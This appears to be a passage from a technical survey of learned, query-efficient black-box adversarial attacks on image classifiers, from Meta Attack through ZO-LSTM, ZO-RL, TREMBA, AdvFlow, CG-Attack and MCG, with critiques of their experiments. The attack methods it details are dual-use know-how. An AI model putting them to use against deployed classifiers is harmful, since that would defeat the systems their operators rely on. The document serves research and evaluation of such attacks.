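On every $m$-th step, the attacker measures slopes on the victim. The previous gradient map determines which $q$ coordinates to test, and each takes two queries. The attacker then fine-tunes the network with a few gradient steps on

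$$\sum_{i\in I}\big([A_\theta(x_t)]_i-\hat g_i\big)^2,$$

where $I$ is the set of chosen coordinates and $\hat g_i$ is the measured slope at coordinate $i$. The image moves along the measured slopes on this step. Although the error covers only $q$ coordinates, fine-tuning also changes the predictions everywhere else, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image.

On tiny-ImageNet, Du and colleagues set $q=500$ and $m=3$, so each measurement covers about 4% of the 12,288 coordinates and takes 1,000 queries. With the three label checks, every three steps take 1,003 queries. The untargeted attacks on ResNet34 took 3,268 queries on average, or a little over three rounds of fine-tuning and about ten steps. On CIFAR-10, with $q=500$ and $m=5$, five steps take 1,005 queries, so the reported mean of 1,583 is about one and a half rounds.

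Query counts must vary widely between images. On tiny-ImageNet, an attack that succeeds on its first or second step takes one or two queries, but one that needs a third step takes 1,003.

Between measurements, the attack has no safeguard against a bad prediction. Each label check also returns the victim's scores, which would show whether the last step made the attack worse, but the algorithm uses only the label and keeps the step regardless. Random search would use the same query to reject a harmful change, and P-RGF at least checks its surrogate every ten steps.

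As written, the algorithm starts the attack on each new image from the original meta-trained weights, so fine-tuning helps later steps on the same image but not attacks on later images.

Du and colleagues chose $q$ and the step size $\beta$ by trying several values on CIFAR-10. Raising $q$ from 350 to 600 increased the success rate, but also the number of queries and the size of the perturbation. Larger steps increased the success rate and reduced the number of queries, but also increased the size of the perturbation. They settled on $q=500$ and $\beta=0.004$ as a compromise.

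### How close the predictions come

In untargeted attacks, measured on the tiny-ImageNet ResNet34, the network's predictions had an average cosine of 0.356 with the victim's gradient, so they recovered about 0.127 of its squared length. An attacker would need about 1,560 random directions to recover as much, and 500 would recover about 0.04.

Du and colleagues compare this with a cosine of 0.395 for ZOO. That figure is a poor guide to the best achievable accuracy, because a finite-difference estimate covering every coordinate should have a cosine close to 1. ZOO's value is probably low because ZOO updates a small batch of coordinates at a time, a procedure that Zhai, Zou and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards High Transferability on Neural Network for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

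In targeted attacks, the network's cosine fell to 0.225, while ZOO's fell only to 0.363. The network recovered about 5% of the gradient's squared length and ZOO about 13%. One likely reason is that the network receives only the image as input, which doesn't identify the class the attacker wants to reach. Its training gradients show how to move away from the true class. It can learn about the target class only through fine-tuning, which uses 500 measured slopes at a time.

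### Untargeted results

Du and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. They compared Meta Attack with several earlier attacks, including AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that estimates gradients in a smaller space and uses a decoder to enlarge the result to image size. The table gives the mean number of queries, with success rates in brackets.

| Victim | Meta Attack | AutoZOOM | Bandits |
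|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 749 (100%) | 2,412 (100%) | 3,771 (73%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1,583 (94%) | 3,112 (100%) | 4,491 (91%) |
| tiny-ImageNet, VGG19 | 3,278 (99%) | 8,904 (100%) | 9,159 (78%) |
| tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 | 3,268 (99%) | 9,770 (100%) | 9,978 (73%) |

Meta Attack used about half as many queries as AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10 and about a third as many on tiny-ImageNet. Meta Attack's lower success rate on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to explain the difference there. If the means cover only successful attacks, as is usual, each of its failures would have to count as about 27,000 queries to raise its mean over all images to AutoZOOM's 3,112. Du and colleagues also compared Meta Attack, ZOO and AutoZOOM at a range of query budgets on both datasets, and Meta Attack had the highest success rate at every budget.

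They also compared Meta Attack with two label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and Opt-attack, which needed 17,010 and 20,407 queries on CIFAR-10. Those attacks receive much less information per query, so the gap is weak evidence for the value of a learned prior.

The perturbations in these experiments were very small. On CIFAR-10, their mean $\ell_2$ size was 0.34 for Meta Attack, 0.28 for AutoZOOM and 0.33 for Bandits. The formula Cheng and colleagues used to set their $\ell_2$ bound would allow about 1.75 on a CIFAR-10 image. Small perturbations are harder to find, which helps explain why every attack in the table needed so many queries.

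The limit on perturbation size can also change which attack looks better. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2021) allowed perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 4.6, and Meta Attack then needed 15 to 25 times as many queries as Bandits in untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 victims. They attributed this to Meta Attack's query-heavy gradient estimates and its training on natural images rather than the altered images that arise during an attack. Their test was not an exact replication, because they used 125 coordinates per measurement instead of the original 500.

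### Targeted attacks lose successes

For targeted attacks, Du and colleagues chose the next class in the dataset's numbering as the target, so an image of class 3 had to be classified as class 4. The targeted comparison does not include Bandits.

| Victim | Meta Attack | AutoZOOM | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 1,299 (100%) | 6,174 (95%) | 23,552 (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 3,667 (93%) | 9,082 (100%) | 66,400 (100%) |
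| tiny-ImageNet, VGG19 | 11,498 (54%) | 53,778 (87%) | 119,648 (74%) |
| tiny-ImageNet, ResNet34 | 12,897 (54%) | 52,174 (95%) | 88,966 (60%) |

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparative evaluation of black-box attacks, credits Meta Attack with significantly reducing the queries needed for targeted attacks. On MNIST, it did so with no drop in its success rate. On tiny-ImageNet, it used less than a quarter of AutoZOOM's queries but failed on almost half of the images. Du and colleagues nevertheless describe its success rates as comparable to those of the earlier attacks.

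Because the success rates differ so much, whether Meta Attack or AutoZOOM used fewer queries overall on tiny-ImageNet depends on how many queries each failure counts as. If the means again cover only successes, Meta Attack has the lower overall mean as long as each failure counts as fewer than about 123,000 queries on VGG19 or 104,000 on ResNet34. Those thresholds are high, but ZOO's successful attacks on VGG19 averaged almost 120,000 queries. Meta Attack therefore suits an attacker who can move on to another image after a failure. AutoZOOM was the better choice in these experiments for an attacker who needs a particular image to receive a particular label.

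On CIFAR-10, the targeted attacks still succeeded 93% of the time, but their mean perturbation was 0.77, about 50% larger than AutoZOOM's 0.51.

### How much the training contributes

Meta Attack can fool the classifier on many images even when its network starts with random weights. Du and colleagues compared random and meta-trained starting weights on all three datasets. On average, meta-training reduced queries by 30% and perturbation size by 16%, and raised the success rate by 7%. The untrained version works because the attacker still measures the victim's gradient every few steps, moves the image along it and trains the network on it. Much of the reduction in queries relative to ZOO must therefore come from the rest of the algorithm, including measuring only a few coordinates at a time.

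They also used a network trained on CIFAR-10 images and models to attack the tiny-ImageNet victims, and one trained on tiny-ImageNet to attack the CIFAR-10 victim. In untargeted attacks, these networks needed 8% to 12% more queries than networks trained on the matching dataset, with almost the same success rates. If the average saving of 30% from meta-training applies here, a randomly initialised network would need about 43% more. Most of what the network learned therefore seems to be general properties of image gradients, such as the similarity between neighbouring pixels that Bandits exploits with its tiles.

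In targeted attacks on the tiny-ImageNet ResNet34, the network trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 69% of images, compared with 54% for the network trained on tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network also used about 4% more queries and made larger perturbations, so it wasn't necessarily a better prior. But the result suggests that training on the right images and similar models helped little in targeted attacks.

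Another experiment on MNIST compared four ways of preparing the network. The success rate was 100% for all of them except random weights, which reached 91.2% in untargeted attacks and 89.5% in targeted ones.

| Preparation of the network | Untargeted queries | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training on true gradients | 1,103 | 1,971 |
| Meta-training on ZOO's estimated gradients | 1,130 | 2,105 |
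| Ordinary training on one source model | 1,899 | 2,905 |
| Random weights | 1,721 | 3,040 |

Du and colleagues conclude that training on one source model is about as good as no training. The query counts are similar, but the trained network succeeded on every image, while the random one failed on about a tenth of them. The images on which only the trained network succeeded were probably harder and would have raised its mean query count. If each untargeted attack that failed with the random network counted as more than about 3,700 queries, the trained network would have the lower mean.

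In untargeted attacks, the meta-trained network needed 42% fewer queries than a network trained in the ordinary way on one model, and in targeted attacks it needed 32% fewer. However, the two networks differed in both the training method and the number of source models. The experiment did not include ordinary joint training on the same set of models, so it cannot separate the benefit of Reptile from the benefit of training on several models. With one inner step, Reptile and joint training would be identical.

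The network trained on estimated gradients did almost as well as the one trained on true gradients, so an attacker may not need the source models' weights. But collecting the training data this way takes many queries. An MNIST image has 784 values, so estimating full gradients for 10,000 images would take 15.7 million queries per source model. That is practical for models running on the attacker's own computer, but it would cost almost $38,000 per model at the price Ilyas and colleagues cite, $2.40 per thousand queries.

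The MNIST query counts also differ, without explanation, between the paper's main results and its appendix. The main results give Meta Attack a mean of 749 queries in untargeted attacks and 1,299 in targeted ones. The appendix gives 1,103 and 1,971 and labels them as the reported results. The success rates agree, and the perturbation sizes are almost identical. Meta Attack uses fewer queries than AutoZOOM on either set of numbers, but the reduction for untargeted attacks is 69% with the main figures and 54% with the appendix figures. The comparison between ways of preparing the network does not depend on the main results, so it is safer if all four of its rows come from the same experimental setup.

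### Replacing the coordinate measurements

Later researchers kept the network and changed how the attacker corrects it. *Dynamic Meta Attack* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the released code and introduces dynamic fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues kept the Reptile training and the periodic corrections but replaced the coordinate measurements with NES, so each correction estimates the whole gradient from random directions.

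With 200 pairs of random directions, each correction in their attack takes 400 queries. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the untargeted attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 960 queries, or between two and three corrections. It used fewer queries than Meta Attack's 1,583 and had a higher success rate than Meta Attack's 94%, but its mean perturbation was 1.2, about three and a half times as large as Meta Attack's.

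Their comparison with the same attack run without the network is also doubtful. They report 8,000 queries for that version, which is exactly 20 steps of 400 queries. It therefore seems to have used its full schedule on every image, while the version with the network stopped as soon as the victim misclassified the image. If so, some of the reported 88% saving came from stopping early rather than from the network.

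## 2019 to 2021: learned update rules and sampling rules

Meta Attack's network predicts gradients, but its designers hand-picked the size of each step and the rule for choosing which coordinates to measure. *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Ruan, Xiong and colleagues, October 2019) introduced ZO-LSTM, which trains networks to set both the step and the sampling of directions. It estimates the gradient from random directions and adds two small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. UpdateRNN turns the noisy estimate into a step, and QueryRNN sets how strongly the next random directions vary each pixel value.

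### Two networks inside the attack

The attacker minimises

$$J(x)=\max\Big\{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x),\,0\Big\}+c\,\|x-x_0\|_1 ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $F_j$ is the victim's score for class $j$ and $c$ is a fixed weight. Once the victim misclassifies the image, the first term is zero and the attack can lower $J$ only by shrinking the perturbation.

At each step, UpdateRNN receives the gradient estimate $\hat g_t$ and outputs the change to the image:

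$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\mathrm{UpdateRNN}(\hat g_t).$$

ZO-LSTM applies the same network to every pixel value, with a separate memory for each. This memory lets it average out noise over several steps, as Bandits does with its running guess, but training determines how quickly old estimates fade. Because the network processes one value at a time, it works on images of any size. But its input includes neither the pixel's position nor its neighbours, so it can't use the similarity between neighbouring gradients that makes tiles effective. Meta Attack's network can predict a gradient from the image before any query, whereas ZO-LSTM must estimate each new image's gradient from the victim's outputs.

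QueryRNN also works on one value at a time. It takes the latest gradient estimate and the latest step, and predicts a variance for each coordinate:

$$V_t=\mathrm{QueryRNN}(\hat g_{t-1},\,x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The attacker draws the next directions from a Gaussian with diagonal covariance $V_t$. If recent estimates and steps have been large at some pixel, the network can raise the variance there so that the next queries perturb that pixel more.

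Concentrating the queries in this way can recover much more of the gradient with the same number of queries. Suppose that 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image hold half of the gradient's squared length. Twenty random directions over the whole image recover 20/784 of the squared length on average, or about 0.026. Twenty random directions confined to those 100 pixels recover 0.5 × 20/100 = 0.10, almost four times as much.

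The drawback is that the gradient estimate becomes biased. With covariance $V$, its average is approximately $Vg$ instead of the true gradient $g$, so it exaggerates the gradient at pixels with high variance and shrinks it at the others. This bias can reinforce itself, because a pixel with almost no variance gets an estimate near zero, which provides little signal for QueryRNN to raise that pixel's variance later. Ruan and colleagues found that the lower variance of the estimates sped up convergence, but that too much bias could leave the attack stuck at a poor solution.

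At test time they therefore switch at random between the predicted covariance and the plain one:

$$V_t'=X\,V_t+(1-X)\,I,\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p).$$

At each step, the attacker uses the predicted variances with probability $p$ and otherwise samples all pixels equally, so it still measures every pixel occasionally. It also rescales $V_t'$ to the same norm as $I$, so that QueryRNN changes where the directions are concentrated but not their overall size.

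### Training over whole attacks

Meta Attack's training compares each predicted gradient with a true one. ZO-LSTM's training has no correct step to copy, so Ruan and colleagues run the optimiser for $T$ steps and add up the attack loss along the way:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\omega_t\,J(x_t)+\lambda\,\|V_t-I\|^2\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of both networks, and the $\omega_t$ are fixed weights on the steps. Summing over the attack's steps favours optimisers that lower the loss early as well as those that end with a low loss. The $\lambda$ term discourages variances far from 1.

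Ruan and colleagues first train UpdateRNN with ordinary Gaussian directions, then freeze its weights and train QueryRNN. To pass derivatives through the random sampling, they draw a standard Gaussian vector $z$ and set $u=V_t^{1/2}z$, so all the randomness is in $z$ and $u$ is a differentiable function of the predicted variances.

### New images, same victim

Ruan and colleagues used one MNIST classifier and one CIFAR-10 classifier. For each, they trained the ZO-LSTM optimiser on 100 correctly classified images and tested it on another 100, with 20 random directions per step on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. They compared ZO-LSTM with zeroth-order versions of gradient descent, sign-based descent and Adam, which adapts its step size to each coordinate. On both datasets, ZO-LSTM's average loss fell faster and ended lower.

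None of the three rivals in this comparison uses tiles or a surrogate, so the curves don't show whether ZO-LSTM would beat Bandits or P-RGF. The curves also combine progress toward fooling the victim with later reductions in the size of the perturbation. A lower final loss may therefore reflect a smaller perturbation, which is useful, rather than fewer queries to the first misclassification.

Ruan and colleagues tested each network's contribution by running ZO-LSTM without QueryRNN and then replacing UpdateRNN with plain gradient descent. Each network improved the loss curves. On MNIST, QueryRNN also raised the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, and the improvement grew with the number of directions per step. The cosine is more direct evidence for the learned sampling rule than the loss curves are, because it doesn't depend on step size.

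The test images were new, but the victim was the classifier used in training. An optimiser could have adjusted to the typical size of that classifier's gradients, and the experiment didn't test whether this adjustment fails on another network.

In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues changed both the dataset and the victim by fine-tuning the optimiser trained on MNIST on the CIFAR-10 attack. The results were comparable to training on CIFAR-10 from the beginning, but the fine-tuning used the CIFAR-10 victim, so the optimiser had again trained on the classifier it was tested against. They also found that a learned optimiser did not transfer easily when the new problem needed a different ratio of step size to gradient size, so they multiplied its steps by a factor tuned on the new task. An attacker facing an unknown victim would need queries for that tuning too.

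*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) also trains a recurrent network to produce attack steps, but for attackers who can compute the model's gradients. Its training, unlike ZO-LSTM's, checks how well the learned optimiser carries over to new victim models. With three defended models, for example, training can update the optimiser on two, test the update on the third, and then change which model is held out.

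Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later applied learned sampling variances to fine-tuning language models. Their paper, *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, cites ZO-LSTM as an earlier small-scale success. They train small networks to predict one variance for each block of a language model's weights, or 291 variances for an eight-billion-parameter model. After training on a single dataset, their optimiser reached a lower loss than every rival in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset.

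Zhang and colleagues trained a separate optimiser for each base model, and they warn that learned optimisers often transfer poorly between architectures. The warning applies only loosely to attacks, because a new architecture in fine-tuning changes the weights that the optimiser adjusts, while an attacker who switches to a new victim model still adjusts the same pixels. The loss surface does change with the victim, and ZO-LSTM's sensitivity to gradient scale is a reason to expect somewhat worse performance.

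### Training without the victim's gradients

The sum over the attack makes training expensive for anyone who can only query the victim. To improve UpdateRNN, the attacker needs to know how $J$ changes with the image at every step, which requires the gradient of $J$ with respect to the image. Ruan and colleagues propose estimating it one coordinate at a time, which takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. A training run of 200 steps then takes

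$$200\times 6{,}144=1{,}228{,}800$$

queries, or about 1.2 million. The optimiser's own estimates, at 51 queries per step, add less than 1%. At the price of $2.40 per thousand that Ilyas and colleagues cite, a single run on a single image would cost about $2,950. One pass through the 100 training images would take about 123 million queries and cost almost $295,000. Sending the queries in parallel saves time, but not money.

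MNIST images are smaller, and a run takes 313,600 queries. The second training stage could need more queries on either dataset. The predicted variances affect the loss at every point the attacker probes, so an exact derivative would also require the gradient at each of those points.

The released code, ryoungj's repository *Zeroth-Order Learning to Learn*, avoids spending queries on training by assuming access to the classifier's weights. It trains the optimiser with the classifier's true gradients by default, and can instead estimate them from queries, which takes more computation. Someone who has the true gradients could attack the same classifier directly, without training an optimiser, so the default makes practical sense only if the optimiser will later attack a different victim. Ruan and colleagues' main test leaves out that case. Training on the real victim through queries would be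 worthwhile only over a very large number of later attacks.

### A policy that chooses the direction

QueryRNN changes the distribution from which the attacker draws directions, but each draw is still random. *Learning Sampling Policy for Faster Derivative Free Optimization* (Zhai, Gu and Huang, April 2021) introduced ZO-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network to choose each direction. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trying actions and observing rewards, so training needs only the victim model's outputs, not its gradients.

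The 2021 paper defines the reward as the value of the gradient estimate. That is a strange choice for a minimisation problem, since the gradient becomes small near a minimum. Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Sampling Policy to Achieve Fewer Queries for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, give a clearer version. The policy $\pi$ takes the current image $x_k$ and outputs one direction, the attacker measures the slope along it and takes a step, and the reward is the resulting drop in loss:

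$$r_k=J(x_k)-J(x_{k+1}).$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total drop over the attack, however quickly it happens. Zhai, Shi and colleagues multiply later rewards by increasing powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0.9 and 0.99, so the same drop adds more to the total when it comes earlier.

On MNIST, one direction with a cosine of about 0.11 is worth ten random ones, and it takes two queries instead of eleven.

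They train the policy with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for actions that can vary continuously. One network, the actor, outputs the direction. Another, the critic, estimates the total future reward $Q$ of taking direction $a$ at image $x$. The critic learns by moving $Q(x_k,a_k)$ towards

$$r_k+\gamma\,Q'\big(x_{k+1},\pi'(x_{k+1})\big),$$

where $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly updated copies of the two networks, which keep the target from shifting too fast. The actor's weights then change in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. During training, the attacker mixes random noise into the chosen direction so that the policy also sees the results of other choices. ZO-RL can take this noise from QueryRNN's distribution, a combination called ZO-RL-LSTM.

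An untrained actor would choose useless directions, so training starts with gradient estimates from several random directions. The algorithm compares each of these estimates with the one from the actor's single direction and switches permanently to the actor once their cosine similarity reaches a threshold. Zhai, Shi and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6, which look too high for MNIST. With 20 random directions, even the exact gradient would have a cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{20/784}\approx 0.16$ with the random estimate. The algorithm as described would almost never switch unless the random directions were already concentrated on a small part of the image. The published gains may therefore depend on a detail missing from the description.

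The 2021 attack experiment used 50 MNIST images for training and 50 for testing, on the same classifier. Every method used 20 directions per step for 200 steps, about 4,200 queries per attack. In plots of loss against steps, ZO-RL's loss fell faster than random sampling's under all three update rules. Zhai, Gu and Huang report that ZO-RL also beat methods with a learned sampling distribution most of the time.

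Zhai, Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by plotting loss against queries and giving each method its own best number of directions. ZO-RL needed fewer queries than random sampling and ZO-LSTM, especially late in the attack, and ZO-RL-LSTM did best. The late gains probably matter less to an attacker who would stop at the first misclassification. One plot runs to 8,000 queries, while Meta Attack needed a mean of roughly 750 to 1,100 to fool an MNIST classifier, so much of the later progress may have come from shrinking perturbations that already worked. Neither version of the study reports a success rate or the mean number of queries to a first success.

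All the image attacks in both versions are on MNIST. Scaling ZO-RL to larger images would be harder than scaling ZO-LSTM, because ZO-RL's actor takes the whole image as input and must output a full direction. For CIFAR-10, the actor would have to choose 3,072 numbers at once and learn from a single reward for all of them.

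## 2019 to 2023: generators that learn a distribution of perturbations

ZO-LSTM and ZO-RL learn how to take the next step of a search. Other researchers trained networks, called generators, that produce a complete perturbation in one step. A generator turns random numbers into perturbations, so training it amounts to learning a probability distribution over perturbations. If a perturbation drawn from that distribution is likely to fool the victim model, one query can be enough. Otherwise, the attacker uses the victim's outputs to adjust the distribution and draws again.

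The search method comes from NATTACK, a 2019 attack that looks for a whole distribution of adversarial images around the original instead of a single one. Let $G(z)$ be the image that the attack builds from a random vector $z$, and let $\ell$ be the first term of ZO-LSTM's objective, the true class's lead over its nearest rival, which is zero once the victim misclassifies the image. NATTACK draws $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and moves $\mu$ to lower the average loss. The gradient of that average is

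$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(G(z))\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2}\Big].$$

To estimate it, the attacker draws several vectors, queries the victim with the resulting images, and weights each vector's offset from $\mu$ by the loss of its image. This requires no derivative of $G$ or of the victim. In NATTACK, $G$ is a fixed formula that converts each number separately into a pixel value. The later methods replace this formula with a trained network.

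These attacks rely on two kinds of transfer. In transfer across models, a perturbation made on one classifier also fools another classifier on the same image. In transfer across images, experience with some images helps with others, even if the classifier stays the same. An extreme case is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many images. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the two kinds model-level and example-level transferability. They argue that most earlier attacks that combined a surrogate with queries relied only on transfer across models, with Meta Attack as the exception. P-RGF, for instance, carries nothing over from one image to the next.

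### TREMBA: a compressed search space

In late 2019, Huang and Zhang introduced TREMBA (transferable embedding based black-box attack), which trains an encoder and a decoder to produce perturbations that fool a surrogate. The encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and the decoder expands the vector into a perturbation. During an attack, both networks stay fixed. The encoder supplies a starting vector, and NES updates that vector using queries to the victim.

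The short vector makes the search easier. If it has 1,000 entries, fifty random directions recover on average 5% of the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the vector. For the gradient with respect to a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the figure is about 0.03%. However, the attacker can reach only the perturbations that the decoder can produce. If the victim's weaknesses differ from the surrogate's, the perturbations that would fool it may lie outside that set, in which case more queries won't help.

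### AdvFlow: a flow trained on clean images

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, trained their generator without any classifier. It is a normalizing flow, a network $f$ that turns Gaussian noise $z$ into an image $x$ and can also run backwards, so every image has exactly one code $z=f^{-1}(x)$. Because $f$ is invertible, the probability density of an image has an exact formula:

$$p(x)=p(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}.$$

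The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches volume around $z$. In one dimension, a flow that doubles every number spreads its outputs over twice the range, so their density halves. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average log-density of the training images. This pulls the images' codes towards the centre of the Gaussian, where $p(z)$ is high, while the determinant stops the flow from squeezing all the codes together.

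AdvFlow needs no source classifier because this objective contains only images, with no labels and no class scores or gradients from a classifier. The same flow can therefore be used to attack any victim that classifies similar images. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained the flow on the victim's own training images in their main experiments, but got almost the same results with separate images.

To attack an image, the attacker computes its code $z_0=f^{-1}(x)$, adds a random offset $\zeta$ to the code, runs the flow forwards and moves the resulting image back inside the norm ball if necessary. The flow stays fixed, and queries adjust only the mean $m$ of the offset. For small offsets,

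$$f(z_0+\zeta)\approx x+A\zeta,\qquad \zeta\sim\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2I),$$

where $A$ is the matrix of the flow's derivatives at $z_0$. The perturbation is then approximately Gaussian with mean $Am$ and covariance $\sigma^2AA^{\top}$. In NATTACK, each number controls one pixel value, so $A$ is diagonal and the noise at each pixel is independent. A flow mixes the numbers, which gives neighbouring pixels related changes that follow the structure of the picture. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect.

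AdvFlow is meant to produce perturbations that are hard to detect, since many detectors rely on adversarial images coming from a different distribution than clean ones. It does less to reduce the number of queries. An invertible flow needs as many inputs as outputs, so the code of a CIFAR-10 image still has 3,072 entries and the search space is no smaller than the image space. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020), AdvFlow averaged between 841 and 1,079 queries on four CIFAR-10 victim models, while NATTACK averaged between 676 and 902. On ImageNet, AdvFlow needed fewer queries than NATTACK on three of four victim models.

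Not using a surrogate can help when the victim has an unfamiliar architecture. Yin and colleagues ran targeted attacks on four ImageNet victims with a limit of 10,000 queries, and trained TREMBA on a ResNet-50. The table shows success rates.

| Victim | TREMBA | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| VGG-16 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| WRN-50 (a wider ResNet) | 60.2% | 61.4% |
| Inception v3 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

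Yin and colleagues cite TREMBA's lower success rates on WRN-50 and Inception v3 as evidence that it generalises poorly. The WRN-50 result doesn't support this, because AdvFlow did about as badly there without having learned from any surrogate. The Inception v3 result is much better evidence, because TREMBA failed on most images while AdvFlow failed on few. Square Attack, which involves no training, reached a success rate of at least 99% on all four victims in the same experiments.

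### CG-Attack: copying part of a flow

Feng and colleagues designed CG-Attack for the problem TREMBA has on Inception v3. They call the differences between surrogate and victim models "surrogate biases", and they handle these by copying only part of what a generator learned on surrogates.

Their generator is a conditional flow. It takes the original image $x$ as a second input and produces a perturbation rather than an image:

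$$\delta=g_\phi(z;x),\qquad z=\mu+s\odot z_0,\qquad z_0\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The weights $\phi$ define the mapping from $z$ to a perturbation. The vectors $\mu$ and $s$ set the centre and spread of the Gaussian from which $z$ is drawn. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The usual way to train a flow would require a large collection of successful perturbations, and each of those would take an attack on a surrogate. Feng and colleagues instead define a target distribution from the surrogates' average loss $\ell_s$,

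$$P(\delta\mid x)\propto e^{-\lambda\,\ell_s(x+\delta)}\quad\text{for }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

and train the flow to match it by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At each training step, they draw 32 samples from the flow and score them on the surrogates. They set $\lambda=20$ on CIFAR-10, so a perturbation with a loss 0.1 higher than another's has $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its probability. The flow thus also learns from near misses.

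The attack keeps $\phi$ fixed and uses queries to adjust $\mu$ and $s$ with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. In each round, it draws 20 candidates, moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ten, and updates the spread. The reported median query counts are mostly 1, 21, 41 and so on, which suggests one initial attempt followed by rounds of 20.

Each victim had three surrogates, all with architectures different from its own. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, CG-Attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images, with mean query counts between 30 and 82 and a median of one. On ImageNet, the means were between 77 and 210. Feng and colleagues compared CG-Attack with methods including P-RGF and Meta Attack, but not with Square Attack.

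CG-Attack's ImageNet results depend heavily on a prior that is not learned. The attack searches only for smooth perturbations on ImageNet, keeping the lowest eighth of the spatial frequencies in each direction, which reduces the 150,528 values to 2,352. In the supplement to the 2022 version, *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, removing this restriction lowered the success rate on ResNet-18 from 97.3% to 73.2% and raised the mean number of queries from 210 to 973. The success rate dropped similarly on the other three victim models. Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of training a flow at full size, but the learned distribution was still not enough by itself. On CIFAR-10, where the images are already small, limiting the frequencies made the attack worse.

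### What the partial-transfer experiment measures

Feng and colleagues assume that different classifiers can share the mapping $\phi$ and need different values only for $\mu$ and $s$. They tested this by varying how many of the generator's parameters the attack learns from queries. The table shows the lowest and highest values from the supplement's results for untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 victims.

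| Parameters learned from queries | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75–92% | not reported |
| $\mu$ and $s$ | 99.9–100% | 30–82 |
| $\mu$, $s$ and the first layer of the flow | 97–99.5% | 108–134 |
| $\mu$, $s$ and every layer | 82–88% | 386–528 |

Learning only $\mu$ and $s$ worked best on every victim, but the comparison with full transfer is unequal. The success rates in the first row match those of another experiment in the supplement, in which the attacker drew one perturbation per image. The other attacks had up to 10,000 queries. The experiment didn't test an attacker who copies the whole flow and keeps drawing new samples from it, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the Gaussian and how much from having more than one try.

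The last two rows are also hard to interpret. A single draw from the copied flow fools each victim on at least 75% of images, so an attack that started from this flow should have a median of one query. But the medians were 41 to 81 when the attack also learned the first layer and 221 to 421 when it learned every layer. The attack probably learned these extra parameters from scratch instead of adjusting copied values. If so, the attack in the last row used no transfer, and the experiment shows that copying the mapping is useful but not that adjusting the copied mapping would be harmful.

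Feng and colleagues found more direct support for the assumption by comparing a flow trained on the victim with one trained on the three surrogates. The symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was between 48 and 91, and it rose to between 225 and 387 after random noise of up to 1% of the largest weight in each layer was added. The two distributions are therefore fairly close, but this doesn't prove that the mappings are the same, because flows with different weights can produce similar distributions.

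CG-Attack needed more queries when Yin and colleagues ran it with one surrogate than when Feng and colleagues ran it with three. Its mean rose from 82 to 230 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 and from 30 to 94 on PyramidNet-110. Having fewer surrogates is a likely cause, although each group also trained its own victim models. On the four ImageNet victims, CG-Attack averaged between 178 and 323 queries and failed on up to 10% of images, while Square Attack averaged between 73 and 211 and failed on fewer than 1%. CG-Attack had the lower median on all four, so it was faster on easy images and much slower on hard ones.

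### MCG: experience from earlier attacks

TREMBA, AdvFlow and CG-Attack all discard the victim model's outputs when an attack ends, but the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) of Yin and colleagues keeps them. MCG treats each image as a task and uses the results from earlier images to prepare for the next one.

The generator is again a conditional flow. Yin and colleagues first fit it to perturbations that projected gradient descent (PGD) found on one surrogate, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They then meta-train it with Reptile. For each image in a batch of 16, they update the generator with four gradient steps towards perturbations that fool the surrogate on that image, then move the shared starting weights towards the average of the 16 resulting sets of weights. Taking four steps per image makes this more than joint training, which is all that Meta Attack's pseudocode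 does.

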